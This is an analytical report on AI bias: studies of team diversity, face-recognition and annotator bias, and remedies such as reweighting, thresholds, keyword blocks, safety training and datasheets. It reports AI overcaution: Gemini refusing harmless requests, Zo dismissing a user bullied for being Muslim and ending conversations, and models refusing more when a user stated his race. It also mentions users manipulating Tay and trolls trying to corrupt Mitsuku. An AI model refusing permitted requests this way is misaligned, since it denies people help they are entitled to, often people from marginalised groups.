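The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing the scatter in their predictions rather than the bias. Perhaps it just prompted people to work more carefully. The engineers who also received the paper did worse than those who received only the reminder, because most of them did not follow the paper's advice.

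The engineers who understood the advice did reduce bias. However, the researchers could not choose at random who would understand it, and those who did may already have been better engineers. Even so, the result suggests that correcting a skewed sample takes a particular skill, which an engineer of any background may or may not have.

### The engineers could not choose their data

The experiment also excluded the choice of data, which is one of the main ways a team could matter. Cowgill and colleagues gave every engineer a finished dataset, so their finding that data matters more than programmers applies only after someone has chosen the data.

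The task was also unusual in having an objective answer for every person. A team that builds a photo app must decide which labels to offer and how much confidence to require before the app displays an insulting one, and it has no test score to check those decisions against. Developers' backgrounds might influence such decisions more than they influence the choice of a prediction method. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to the setting they studied.

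### Face recognition software from different countries

People generally recognise faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) compared real face recognition products to test whether software has a similar weakness that depends on where its developers work.

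The researchers used 13 algorithms from a 2006 competition run by NIST. Five came from China, Japan and Korea, and eight from France, Germany and the United States. For every pair of photos, each algorithm scored how likely it was that both showed the same person. The researchers put these scores on a common scale and added them up by region to produce one combined East Asian algorithm and one combined Western algorithm.

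The first test used about 205,000 pairs of photos of East Asian people and 3.4 million pairs of photos of white people, all aged 18 to 35. At the strict settings that security systems need, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate than the Western one on East Asian faces, and the Western algorithm was more accurate on white faces.

Some of these pairs showed people of different sexes or ages, which makes them easier to tell apart. For a second test, Phillips and colleagues selected 40 pairs of East Asian faces and 40 pairs of white faces, matched for sex and age, and measured accuracy across all possible settings. This time both algorithms did better on white faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western one. The two tests gave different results on which faces were easier overall, but in both, each region's software did relatively better on the region's own majority.

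NIST's 2019 tests fit this pattern. Some Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, with even lower false match rates than on white faces. Grother and colleagues cite the 2011 study and describe the developer's location as a proxy for the racial make-up of the training data. This is an assumption, because NIST received finished programs and did not inspect their training data.

### Why these results cannot separate team from data

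A company in Shanghai probably has mostly Chinese engineers, and it can obtain photos of Chinese people more easily than a company in Paris can. Its customers are more likely to complain about errors on Chinese faces, and it may test its software on local photos before selling it. Any of these differences could produce the results, and comparing companies by country doesn't separate them.

Phillips and colleagues favour the data explanation, but they had no access to the training sets or the source code. All the developers had taken part in an earlier competition, and probably all of them trained on its photos, in which 70% of the people were white and 22% East Asian. The East Asian developers may have used additional East Asian faces before that. This would explain why their software did fairly well on both groups, while the Western software was much better on white faces.

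Kolla and Savadamuthu's retraining experiment shows that data alone can have such an effect, because the same two people trained every network. The regional pattern could therefore have arisen without the engineers' own race directly influencing the results, although their race may have influenced which faces they collected.

Location is also a poor guide to who writes the software. Most of the engineers in Cowgill's experiment were studying at a university whose graduates often join large American internet companies, and more than half of the engineers were East Asian. An algorithm from California may have mainly Asian authors and mainly white faces in its training data. Researchers could begin to separate the influence of the developers from that of the data if they obtained such companies' staff lists and training sets.

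The country results are not evidence that team diversity helps. The Chinese companies that did well on East Asian faces may have had teams as homogeneous as European ones. At most, the results show that software works better for people who resemble those around its developers. A company that sells worldwide could respond by licensing more varied photos instead of hiring a more varied team.

### Human reviewers and the other-race effect

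Phillips and colleagues also tested people, which bears more directly on detection. They showed the 80 matched pairs to 26 students in Texas, 16 of them white and 10 East Asian. The students saw each pair for two seconds and then judged whether it showed one person or two. White students were substantially more accurate on white faces, and East Asian students were slightly more accurate on East Asian faces.

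This could affect how well a team checks its own product. An engineer checking a list of matches for errors may, like the software, confuse two strangers of another race. A reviewer from the affected group would then catch more of the errors. The evidence for this is only indirect, because the 26 students had two-second glances, while a careful tester can take longer or check a record of who is in each photo.

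Grother and colleagues raise the same concern about police searches in which the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, and a reviewer decides whether one of them becomes a suspect. They cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy depends on their own sex and race together with those of the people in the photos.

The effect in humans seems to depend more on experience than on race itself. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which babies, between three and nine months of age, became worse at telling apart faces of other races as they learned from the faces around them. A white engineer who grew up in Seoul might therefore be better at telling Korean faces apart than a Korean American engineer who grew up in a mostly white town.

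### Annotators who judge offensive language

Annotators can influence a system because their judgements become its training labels. A company that wants software to remove abusive posts typically pays people to rate thousands of examples, then trains a classifier to reproduce their ratings. The make-up of the group of annotators therefore affects the data directly.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined who finds which posts offensive. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts on five-point scales for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swear words but insulted nobody. The participants also answered questions about their identity and beliefs.

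The table gives correlations between some of these beliefs and the ratings of the anti-Black posts. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Annotator's belief or attitude | Rated the posts offensive | Rated the posts racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
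| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

The annotators' race mattered much less. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Their ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

Black people made up 13% of the participants. If their share rose to 50% and both groups kept their average ratings, the overall offensiveness score would rise by only about 0.1 points. Replacing annotators who scored high on racist beliefs with low scorers could change the score far more.

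Part of the strong link with racist beliefs is unsurprising, because the scale counts denial of racial inequality as a racist belief and some of the posts expressed much the same opinion. One read, "Where is white history month?" People rarely find a statement offensive if they agree with it. But the problem is no less serious for a company that needs labels, because annotators who share a prejudice may fail to flag posts that express it.

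Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to give the posts in African American English higher ratings than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Annotators with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these harmless posts racist (correlation 0.09).

In the second study, which was closer to ordinary annotation work, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and racist than liberals did, but many of these posts also contained swear words, which may explain some of the difference.

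A classifier trained mainly on ratings from annotators with racist beliefs could therefore remove harmless posts by Black people and leave up insults against them. The labels would be at fault even if the data contained many posts by and about Black people.

### From annotators' ratings to a finished system

Sap and colleagues also ran the 571 posts through Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores how toxic a text is. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of those who scored low (0.17). For posts in African American English, its scores were slightly closer to white annotators' ratings than to Black annotators'.

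These figures do not show that prejudiced annotators trained the system. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference may also have arisen because people with few racist beliefs gave nearly all the anti-Black posts high ratings. Their ratings would then vary too little for any system's scores to correlate strongly with them. Sap and colleagues call this analysis a pilot study.

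A stronger test would be to train the same classifier several times on the same posts, each time with labels from a different group of annotators, and compare which harmless posts each version removed. This would measure how much of the disagreement between annotators ends up in the product.

How developers combine ratings also matters. Many datasets give each post a single label based on the average or majority opinion of a few annotators. If 13% of annotators belong to a group and three random annotators rate each post, members of the group form a majority on fewer than 5% of posts. On the rest, the other annotators can outvote them. Similarly, a small group's errors have little effect on a classifier's average error.

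Selecting annotators for their beliefs may not be enough either. Sap and colleagues note that some developers of hate speech datasets chose annotators with liberal views, and many gave their annotators detailed definitions of hate speech. Researchers have still found bias against African American English in some of these datasets. Even tolerant annotators may misread a dialect they do not know, so familiarity with it could matter more than race or politics.

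### What developers and testers report

Interviews can reveal how a team came to notice a problem, which audits and retraining experiments don't record. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people, including ten data scientists and four testers, from four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included sign language translation and face recognition for a cosmetics company.

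Several interviewees described diverse teams that were better at detecting problems. One recalled that a deaf colleague had led the team to reconsider how people would interact with the product, instead of treating accessibility as a minor extra. Two others said that teams with both men and women had uncovered assumptions based on men's experience. Interviewees also said that less diverse teams tended to concentrate on technical features and overlook how people would feel about using the product.

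The example of the deaf colleague is convincing because a deaf person uses products without sound every day and so has specific knowledge of the difficulties, some of which hearing colleagues could easily fail to imagine. It also shows that the relevant kind of diversity depends on the product. An all-hearing team with equal numbers of men and women might have missed the same problem.

The study cannot show how often diversity helps. The researchers asked interviewees about diversity's role in their projects, so the interviewees were likely to recall times when it had helped. The researchers did not count the faults each team found or measure the finished systems' error rates. They also sought a diverse group of interviewees and had no comparison group of homogeneous teams building the same products. Only one of the 25 interviewees was Black and four were mixed-race, which limits what the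 study can add about failures such as Google's.

de Souza Santos and colleagues also cite research on the disadvantages of diverse teams, which can suffer from misunderstandings and conflict that slow their decisions. They write that little empirical work has examined how a team's diversity affects the fairness of the AI it builds. Ten years after the Tay incident, the team claim still rested largely on what developers remembered.

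*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), another interview study, lists warning signs that a project may produce a biased system. One is that the developers have not considered how varied the users are. Another is that the developers have similar demographic backgrounds, careers or life experiences. The study separates these two problems, which discussions of diversity often merge. A team can have either one without the other. A diverse team in a hurry, for example, may not consider how varied its users are.

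One practitioner in that study said that a system is hard to evaluate if testing includes no analysis of fairness and the company has no policy on bias. Adding testers from more groups, such as the "diverse user groups" in Microsoft's studies of Tay, would not fully solve this procedural problem, because someone must still ask them to look for unfair results and record what they find.

### What workforce figures mean for a single team

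Company-wide figures can be used to estimate roughly how often a team would have no members of a particular group. If a company chose ten people at random from a workforce that was 2% Black, like Google's in 2015, there would be an 82% chance that none of them was Black. If it chose ten from a technical staff that was 17% women, like Microsoft's in 2016, there would be a 16% chance that all of them were men.

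Doubling the Black share of the workforce to 4% would still leave 66% of such teams without a Black member. Companies do not assign staff at random, so the true share could be higher or lower. Even so, a modest change in a company's overall workforce would leave the makeup of most small teams unchanged. The figures that West, Whittaker and Crawford collected in 2019 are therefore better evidence of who gets jobs in the industry than of who examined any particular product.

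A Black engineer on the Photos team might have thought to test for insulting labels, but one person using the app normally would probably have missed a rare fault.

### Which version of the team claim survives

The idea that engineers from under-represented groups write less biased code has the least support. The only experiment here to test it found no such effect for women, although the data was biased against women. The idea might still hold for other groups or for decisions that leave more room for judgement, but an engineer's gender or race is not a substitute for checking the code.

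The evidence for less correlated errors is stronger, because Cowgill and colleagues measured them across hundreds of programs. The practical benefit is narrower than the press coverage suggested, because it requires several independent versions of a system, and the gain in accuracy may not help the group that fares worst. For example, averaging the scores of two photo classifiers would not reliably prevent an insulting label if both had learned from the same skewed photos.

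Better detection fits the Google and Tay cases best. It requires only that somebody recognises a fault and has the authority to get it fixed, not that the affected group's engineers be less biased. The deaf colleague's intervention and Raji's discovery at Clarifai both support it, and the other-race effect is one reason background could matter. But these examples and this possible mechanism don't measure how many more faults a diverse team finds.

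In a better experiment, researchers would randomly assign engineers to mixed or homogeneous teams. Each team would collect its own training data, build the same kind of photo classifier and test it before handing it over. The researchers could then inspect the data, audit the classifiers and count the faults each team had caught, to see whether a team's make-up changed what it built, what it noticed, or both. They could also give a third set of teams, again homogeneous, a checklist of groups and insults to test for, to see whether instructions can substitute for a mixed team.

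## Remedies in the data, the model and its outputs

A team that finds a fault can change the training data, how the system learns from it, or what the system shows users. Each change has drawbacks, and who bears them depends on the change.

### Collecting more varied examples

New pictures help when a model makes errors on a group because its training pictures are too few or too similar, if developers can find them. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they built BUPT-Balancedface, the collection used in several of the retraining experiments. Common training sets at the time drew only 8% of their material from East Asia and India, which have 44% of the world's population. The researchers could get only about 5,000 Asian and 2,000 Indian people from a large collection of celebrity photos, so they searched Google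 for more. They removed wrong pictures with software and by hand, and finished with 1.3 million pictures of 28,000 people.

Balancing a dataset also requires someone to assign people to groups. Wang and Deng relied on nationality and Face++'s software, both of which can be wrong. FairFace, the collection with similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups, is now used for this too. Akgül and colleagues used a FairFace network to estimate the ethnicity and sex of the people in two gaze datasets, and a human annotator corrected its obvious mistakes. The annotator marked ethnicity as "unsure" in about 8% of the larger dataset's pictures, and the researchers left those out of their analysis, so a fairness check can miss people who are hard to classify.

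Wang and Deng built a second collection, BUPT-Globalface, with 2 million pictures whose racial mix roughly matches that of the world's population. When they trained with ArcFace, switching from this collection to the balanced one lowered accuracy by about one point for Caucasian, Indian and Asian faces and raised it by 0.1 points for African faces. The gap narrowed mainly because the system got worse for the other three groups, though the balanced collection was also a third smaller, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

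Adding data sources may work better than cutting one source down to equal numbers from each group. In *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) cite a study in which training on a mixture of three X-ray datasets halved the gaps between patient groups. They credit the diversity of the patients rather than the number of images, but a mixture of three datasets is normally also larger, so its size may also have helped.

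Even for networks trained on balanced data, the gap between Caucasian and African faces widened when Wang and Deng blurred their test pictures.

### The face scans of 2019

In 2019 Google wanted more varied faces for a phone's face-unlock feature. It hired contractors through the staffing agency Randstad to scan volunteers, who received $5 gift cards. That October the New York Daily News, citing interviews with unnamed workers, reported that the contractors had targeted Black people and that in Atlanta they had sought out homeless people, because homeless people were less likely to talk to the media. Some workers said that Randstad managers had urged them to rush volunteers through the consent forms and to say that the phone was not recording.

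The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019) reports that Google suspended the research and began investigating. In an email to colleagues, two executives called the alleged tactics "very disturbing" and said Google had told the contractors to be truthful with volunteers. The executives did not confirm the details. One unnamed worker said no Google manager was present when the order about homeless people was given. Atlanta's city attorney wrote to Google asking for an explanation.

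The accounts are anonymous, but they describe an obvious danger. When a company needs a particular group's faces quickly and pays contractors to find them, the contractors have a reason to approach the people who most need the money. Cost probably didn't stop Google from doing better, since $5 gift cards for 10,000 volunteers would cost $50,000, and Google could easily have paid several times that.

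Some critics reject the aim as well as the method. Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition* quotes Malkia Devich Cyril of MediaJustice, a campaign group, who argued that nobody should make such an invasive technology easier to use against people of colour. The objection is stronger for police searches than for unlocking one's own phone, since a lower error rate does not always benefit a group that the police already watch closely. But the same scans could improve both uses.

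### Synthetic examples and filters

Developers who cannot collect more pictures can create new ones from those they have. One method, mixup, blends two training examples, for instance 70% of one picture's pixel values with 30% of another's, and blends their labels in the same proportions. Solomon and colleagues describe a variant that blends examples from different demographic groups and has made results more even in some image tasks. But a blend contains only what was in the original pictures, so it cannot add a kind of face or lighting that the dataset lacks.

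Solomon and colleagues tested a different kind of synthetic picture: chest X-rays edited to hide the patient's sex and age, so that a diagnostic system could not use these as shortcuts. Their dataset had 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. To check the editing, they had a separate network guess each patient's sex and scored it from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). At a medium strength of editing, the score was about 0.80, roughly 0.10 lower than with an earlier editing method. The editing therefore hid some information, but the network could still often tell men from women. The diagnostic system's average score stayed within five points of its score on unedited X-rays. Its score for the worst-served patients stayed near 0.70, so these figures do not show that the editing helped them.

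Filtering out harmful examples is the natural remedy for abuse in a chatbot's training data, but a filter can make more mistakes about one group's language than another's. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that automatic quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, according to Haq and Saldías (2026) in *Dialect vs Demographics*. The dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major text collections, and a filter against racist abuse can make this under-representation worse.

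### Giving more weight to small groups

Reweighting leaves the training examples unchanged and multiplies each one's error by a weight. Akgül and colleagues used the weight *N*/*N*(*g*), where *N* is the total number of examples and *N*(*g*) is the number from group *g*. With 9,000 examples from group A and 1,000 from group B, each A example has a weight of 1.11 and each B example has a weight of 10, nine times as much.

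In this invented case, training sets a single value *x* between 0, which suits A best, and 1, which suits B best. A's error rate is 2% + 20% × *x*², and B's is 5% + 20% × (1 − *x*)². The weighted average error is lowest when *x* equals B's share of the total weight, so training sets *x* to that value. The last column assumes that 10,000 people use the system, 9,000 from A and 1,000 from B.

| Weight of a B example (A = 1) | *x* | Error on A | Error on B | Total errors |
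|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.2% | 21.2% | 410 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.3% | 16.3% | 455 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 7.0% | 10.0% | 730 |
| 12.2 | 0.575 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 861 |

With a weight of 9, group B has 112 fewer errors and group A has 432 more, which is nearly four extra errors in A for each one avoided in B. With a weight of 3, the ratio is only about two to one.

The last row shows the result of training for the worst-served group. A common method measures each group's error during training and keeps raising the weight of the group with the highest error. Here it closes the gap but almost quadruples A's error rate. If B's remaining errors come from blurred pictures, no weight will remove them, and the method may keep making results worse for A with almost no benefit to B. Developers who don't know people's groups can give extra weight to the examples with the highest errors, but wrongly labelled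 examples have high errors too.

Reweighting reduces accuracy for the majority less when the network is flexible enough to fit both groups at once. In the tests by Akgül and colleagues, it cut the difference between Black and white people's errors in one gaze-estimation model, L2CS-Net, from 1.4 degrees to 0.9. Errors fell by 0.2 degrees for Black people and rose by 0.2 for white people.

But the method was unreliable. The researchers compared five models across four pairs of groups, two sets of test pictures and four measures of fairness, for a total of 160 comparisons. Reweighting improved fairness in 77 of them, as did changing how often training drew each group's pictures. Duplicating pictures improved it in 68.

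On the main test set, reweighting made a model called MCGaze less accurate for both Asian and white people. Its errors rose from 11.3 to 18.3 degrees for Asian people and from 10.3 to 18.5 degrees for white people. This almost eliminated the difference between the two groups, and a statistical test then rated the model fair for that pair. The model's errors fell on the second set of pictures, which makes the result hard to interpret, but a fairness score is still flawed if it improves when everyone is worse off.

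Wang and Deng got more consistent results with another change to training. ArcFace penalises a network unless it separates each person's pictures from other people's by a set margin. Wang and Deng kept the usual margin for Caucasian faces and used a second program to adjust the margins for the other groups during training. On BUPT-Globalface, accuracy rose by about one point for African and Asian faces and fell by 0.3 points for Caucasian faces. On the balanced collection, accuracy rose by as much for African and Asian faces, with no loss for Caucasian faces. The method needs a racial label for every person in the training data, so it has all the problems of assigning such labels.

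### A separate threshold for each group

Developers can also adjust the decision threshold, the score required for a positive result, without retraining the network. In face recognition, raising the threshold for a group with many false matches can bring its false match rate down to that of other groups.

Suppose that scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that pairs of strangers in group B score half a standard deviation higher on average than pairs of strangers in group A. A threshold that gives A a false match rate of 0.1% gives B about 0.5%. Raising B's threshold by half a standard deviation lowers its rate to 0.1%. But if genuine pairs in both groups average five standard deviations above strangers in A, the change also raises B's rate of missed matches from 2.8% to 7.9%. A's error rates stay the same, while the software becomes less likely to mistake members of B for someone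 else but more likely to fail to recognise them. That trade-off may be acceptable in a police search but not at a passport gate.

The system also needs each person's group as an input when it makes a decision. If it predicts the group from the photo and gets it wrong, it applies the wrong threshold. Some systems have no threshold to move because they output a quantity, such as a gaze angle, rather than a yes or no. Akgül and colleagues did not test corrections to finished outputs because the right correction for a gaze angle depends on the picture as well as the person's group.

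### Keyword blocks and Tay's successor

A keyword block checks a message against a list of words and sends a stock reply if it finds a match, whatever else the message contains. Microsoft used such blocks in Zo, Tay's successor, to keep users from drawing it into politics or religion.

In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a reporter who had chatted with Zo for more than a year described the side effects of blocking subjects. Zo responded with sympathy to "I get bullied sometimes" and asked what had happened, but it answered "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" by saying it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a remark about a song played at a bar mitzvah but responded normally to one about going to church. If the user persisted with a blocked subject, Zo ended the conversation.

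Blocking words mainly harmed people from the groups that trolls had abused. Suppose that one in 100 messages that mention Muslims is hostile. Blocking the word then turns away 99 harmless messages for each hostile one, and many of the harmless ones will come from Muslims. This is itself a gap in error rates between groups, which an audit that counted only offensive replies would miss.

The block also failed to stop some offensive replies. In a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". Quartz's examples suggest that the block reacted to users' words, and a block of that kind cannot catch an insult that the chatbot introduces. Microsoft said it had taken action to prevent such replies.

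The New York Times describes blocking a faulty feature, as Google did with the ape labels in Photos, as common in the industry. Blocking a feature does not change the underlying system.

### Approving what a chatbot learns

A company can stop its chatbot from learning from users, or have someone check new material before the chatbot learns from it. Pandorabots, which hosts chatbots, lets its bots remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor must approve anything a bot will repeat to other people. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that trolls from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and had failed because of these safeguards. She gave no figures, but the mechanism is sound because a stranger's message cannot reach other users without the supervisor's approval.

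Human supervision of a chatbot's learning takes labour and slows the learning. Microsoft said Zo's team was working with more than 100 million conversations. At ten seconds each, checking them all would take about 278,000 hours, a year's work for some 140 people. A company would have to check only a sample or let the chatbot learn much less. The supervisors also become annotators, with the same blind spots as other annotators.

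Approval would have stopped users from teaching Tay to insult other people, if Tay learned that way at all. It would not have affected the "repeat after me" game, any abuse in the original data, or Grok's posts, which did not depend on lasting learning.

### Safety training and prejudice against a dialect

Developers of current chatbots rely mainly on safety training. Usually, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people judge racist replies to be worse, the chatbot learns to avoid them.

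In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether this removes prejudice or only its open expression. They gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. One version of the test used 2,019 pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They then compared how likely the model was to describe each writer as, say, intelligent or lazy.

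They compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had been trained with it. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest stereotypes were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

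The open stereotypes became much more positive, while the judgements based on dialect changed so little that the difference could be due to chance. The comparison covers only one pair of models and nine wordings of the question, and the two models may have differed in more than human feedback. But in all 12 models the researchers examined, the stereotypes about the dialect's speakers were more negative than those about African Americans. Larger models understood the dialect better and were less openly prejudiced, yet showed more prejudice against its speakers.

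The prejudice also affected decisions in hypothetical trials where a short text was the only evidence. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for defendants who used African American English and 62.1% for those who used standard English. When the models had to sentence someone for first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for the first group and 22.8% for the second. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not explain the results.

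They trace the prejudice to web text, which includes parodies of Black speech. More documents of that kind would not help. They argue that safety training missed the prejudice because developers know to look for open racism, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The training may even increase bias against African American English. Haq and Saldías report that *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and often scored them lower.

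Tests from 2026 show that the problem persists in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each text in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated standard English more favourably, and the gap was much larger when they were given both versions side by side, as might happen when a model ranks job applicants. Some other versions of LLaMA did not show this increase consistently.

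Naming the dialect made the bias worse, whereas in Hofmann's tests the models were most positive when race was mentioned openly. This may be because safety training covers statements about African Americans but not dialect names.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the prejudice itself. They trained a model to give both versions of a text the score it had given the standard English one. This reduced the difference for some traits when the model rated texts separately, as it had in training, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

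Haq and Saldías studied how chatbots treat users by giving two downloadable models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics and asking for a one-sentence response. When the user claimed to be a Black man, the models refused more often and their answers were less similar to Wikipedia's text. When the instruction was in African American English and did not mention race, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to Wikipedia's text. These answers were also more negative, especially about politics and religion.

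The researchers used a single sentence, refined with a language model's help, to represent the whole dialect, so the result may depend on that sentence's wording. Still, the result fits the idea that the safeguards react to certain words, much as Zo's did. People who state their race get more cautious service, while those who only write in the dialect get fewer safeguards. None of these studies tested the strongest chatbots of late 2026.

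### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature that created pictures of people. Within three weeks users were sharing historically absurd results. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and notes that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people. Google suspended the feature on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

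Google explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The company said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a request for a white veterinarian or for people in a particular historical setting. The model also became more cautious over time than Google had intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

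The correction was reasonable for the requests Google had in mind. Many different people could be walking a dog, so a system that always draws the same kind of person leaves most of them out. But a request for Vikings already limits who should appear, and adding variety regardless makes the picture inaccurate. Like Zo's block, the correction took too little account of context, though it changed pictures of people instead of refusing to discuss them.

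Raghavan does not say how Google tuned the feature, why the model grew more cautious, or why it would have shown too narrow a range without tuning. If the cause was a skewed set of training pictures, the tuning hid the skew without correcting it. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and promised better launch procedures and red-teaming.

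### Removing the cause or hiding the symptom

A remedy can be tested by switching it off, or by changing the input so that it no longer applies. If the fault returns, the remedy had not removed the cause. When Hofmann and colleagues replaced the mention of race with a dialect, the negative stereotypes reappeared. Retraining a network on better data changes the network itself, so there is no separate remedy to switch off.

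Whether a remedy removes the cause of an error or only hides the symptom depends partly on the fault. Changing a threshold removes the cause if the threshold was the only fault, but it hides the symptom if the network cannot tell members of a group apart.

| Remedy | Cause it can remove | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| More varied examples | Too few or too uniform examples | Insulting labels, poor photos from users |
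| Filtering | Abuse in the training data | Harmless text that offends in a new context |
| Reweighting, or training for the worst-served group | A small group's weak influence on training | Missing information about the group |
| Group thresholds | A threshold that suits only one group | Difficulty in telling the group's members apart |
| Keyword blocks | None, unless the word is the whole problem | The association that produced the insult |
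| Approval before learning | Strangers' control over later replies | Abuse in the original data |
| Safety training | Prejudice in situations that the training covers | Prejudice that other inputs trigger |

Blocking an offensive output can still be the right first step, because retraining takes time and the output does harm every day it stays online. But once the complaints stop, the company may lose its reason to fix the underlying problem. Google could have blocked the "gorilla" label for the public and kept an unblocked copy of Photos for its engineers, so they could check after each retraining whether the error was gone.

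## Remedies in testing, hiring and law

Before a company can retrain a network or raise a threshold, someone has to find the fault and have the power to act on it. Changes to testing, hiring and the law aim to make that happen before release, but few of them have been evaluated in controlled trials.

### Reporting accuracy by group

Sarah Bird, who leads the engineering side of Microsoft's responsible AI work, explains in CTech's *Bird's eye view* that the company's disaggregated evaluations cover dialects, accents and incomes as well as sex. The first version of Microsoft's standard, from 2019, told teams to make systems fair but gave little guidance on how, and they struggled to apply it.

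Bird separates accuracy from two problems that need other tests. A credit model may predict accurately and still reinforce an existing inequality, and a chatbot may demean a group of people. The "gorilla" label is an example of the second problem, so a table of accuracy by group might not have shown it.

Face-analysis programs improved after public audits, which is the best evidence that evaluating a system separately for each demographic group reduces failures. But those audits also publicized their results, and a company that measures a gap between groups privately is under less pressure to close it.

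Detecting rare insulting labels also requires very large tests. If a system labels *n* independent photos without an insult, its true rate of insulting labels could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A system that makes no such error on 3,000 photos of Black people could still give insulting labels to one in 1,000 such photos. In an app that holds a billion of them, a million could be labeled this way.

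Testing by group also requires a way to sort people. Buolamwini and Gebru used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. In May 2022 Google released the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a set of ten shades by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, and said it would use the scale to evaluate products including Google Photos.

The ten Monk shades can reveal differences among dark-skinned people that the six Fitzpatrick types would hide, but they leave fewer test pictures per group. If a system fails on 5% of every group, 1,000 photos split evenly give a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points for each Fitzpatrick type and 4.3 for each Monk shade. Google's researchers found that annotators in different parts of the world systematically chose different shades for the same pictures. Testing with the scale reduces errors only if developers act on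 the results.

### Datasheets and model cards

In 2018 Gebru and several colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, a document that records who collected the data and how, whom it covers and what it is suitable for. A model card describes a trained model in the same way and includes its results for different groups. Margaret Mitchell, who later defended Google's removal of the ape labels, led the 2019 paper that introduced model cards.

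A datasheet for Google's training pictures could have settled the disagreement between Zunger and the two former employees if it had included counts of people by skin tone and lighting. A datasheet for Tay would have had to describe the "public data" that Microsoft never identified, but it would not have covered the "repeat after me" game, which was a feature of the chatbot, not its data.

One small experiment suggests that datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws and asked them to think aloud while they worked. The 11 who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. Boyd did not measure whether their finished systems made fewer errors.

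Developers also tend to leave out the most useful parts of model cards. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those most often left empty.

### Sony's consent-based test pictures

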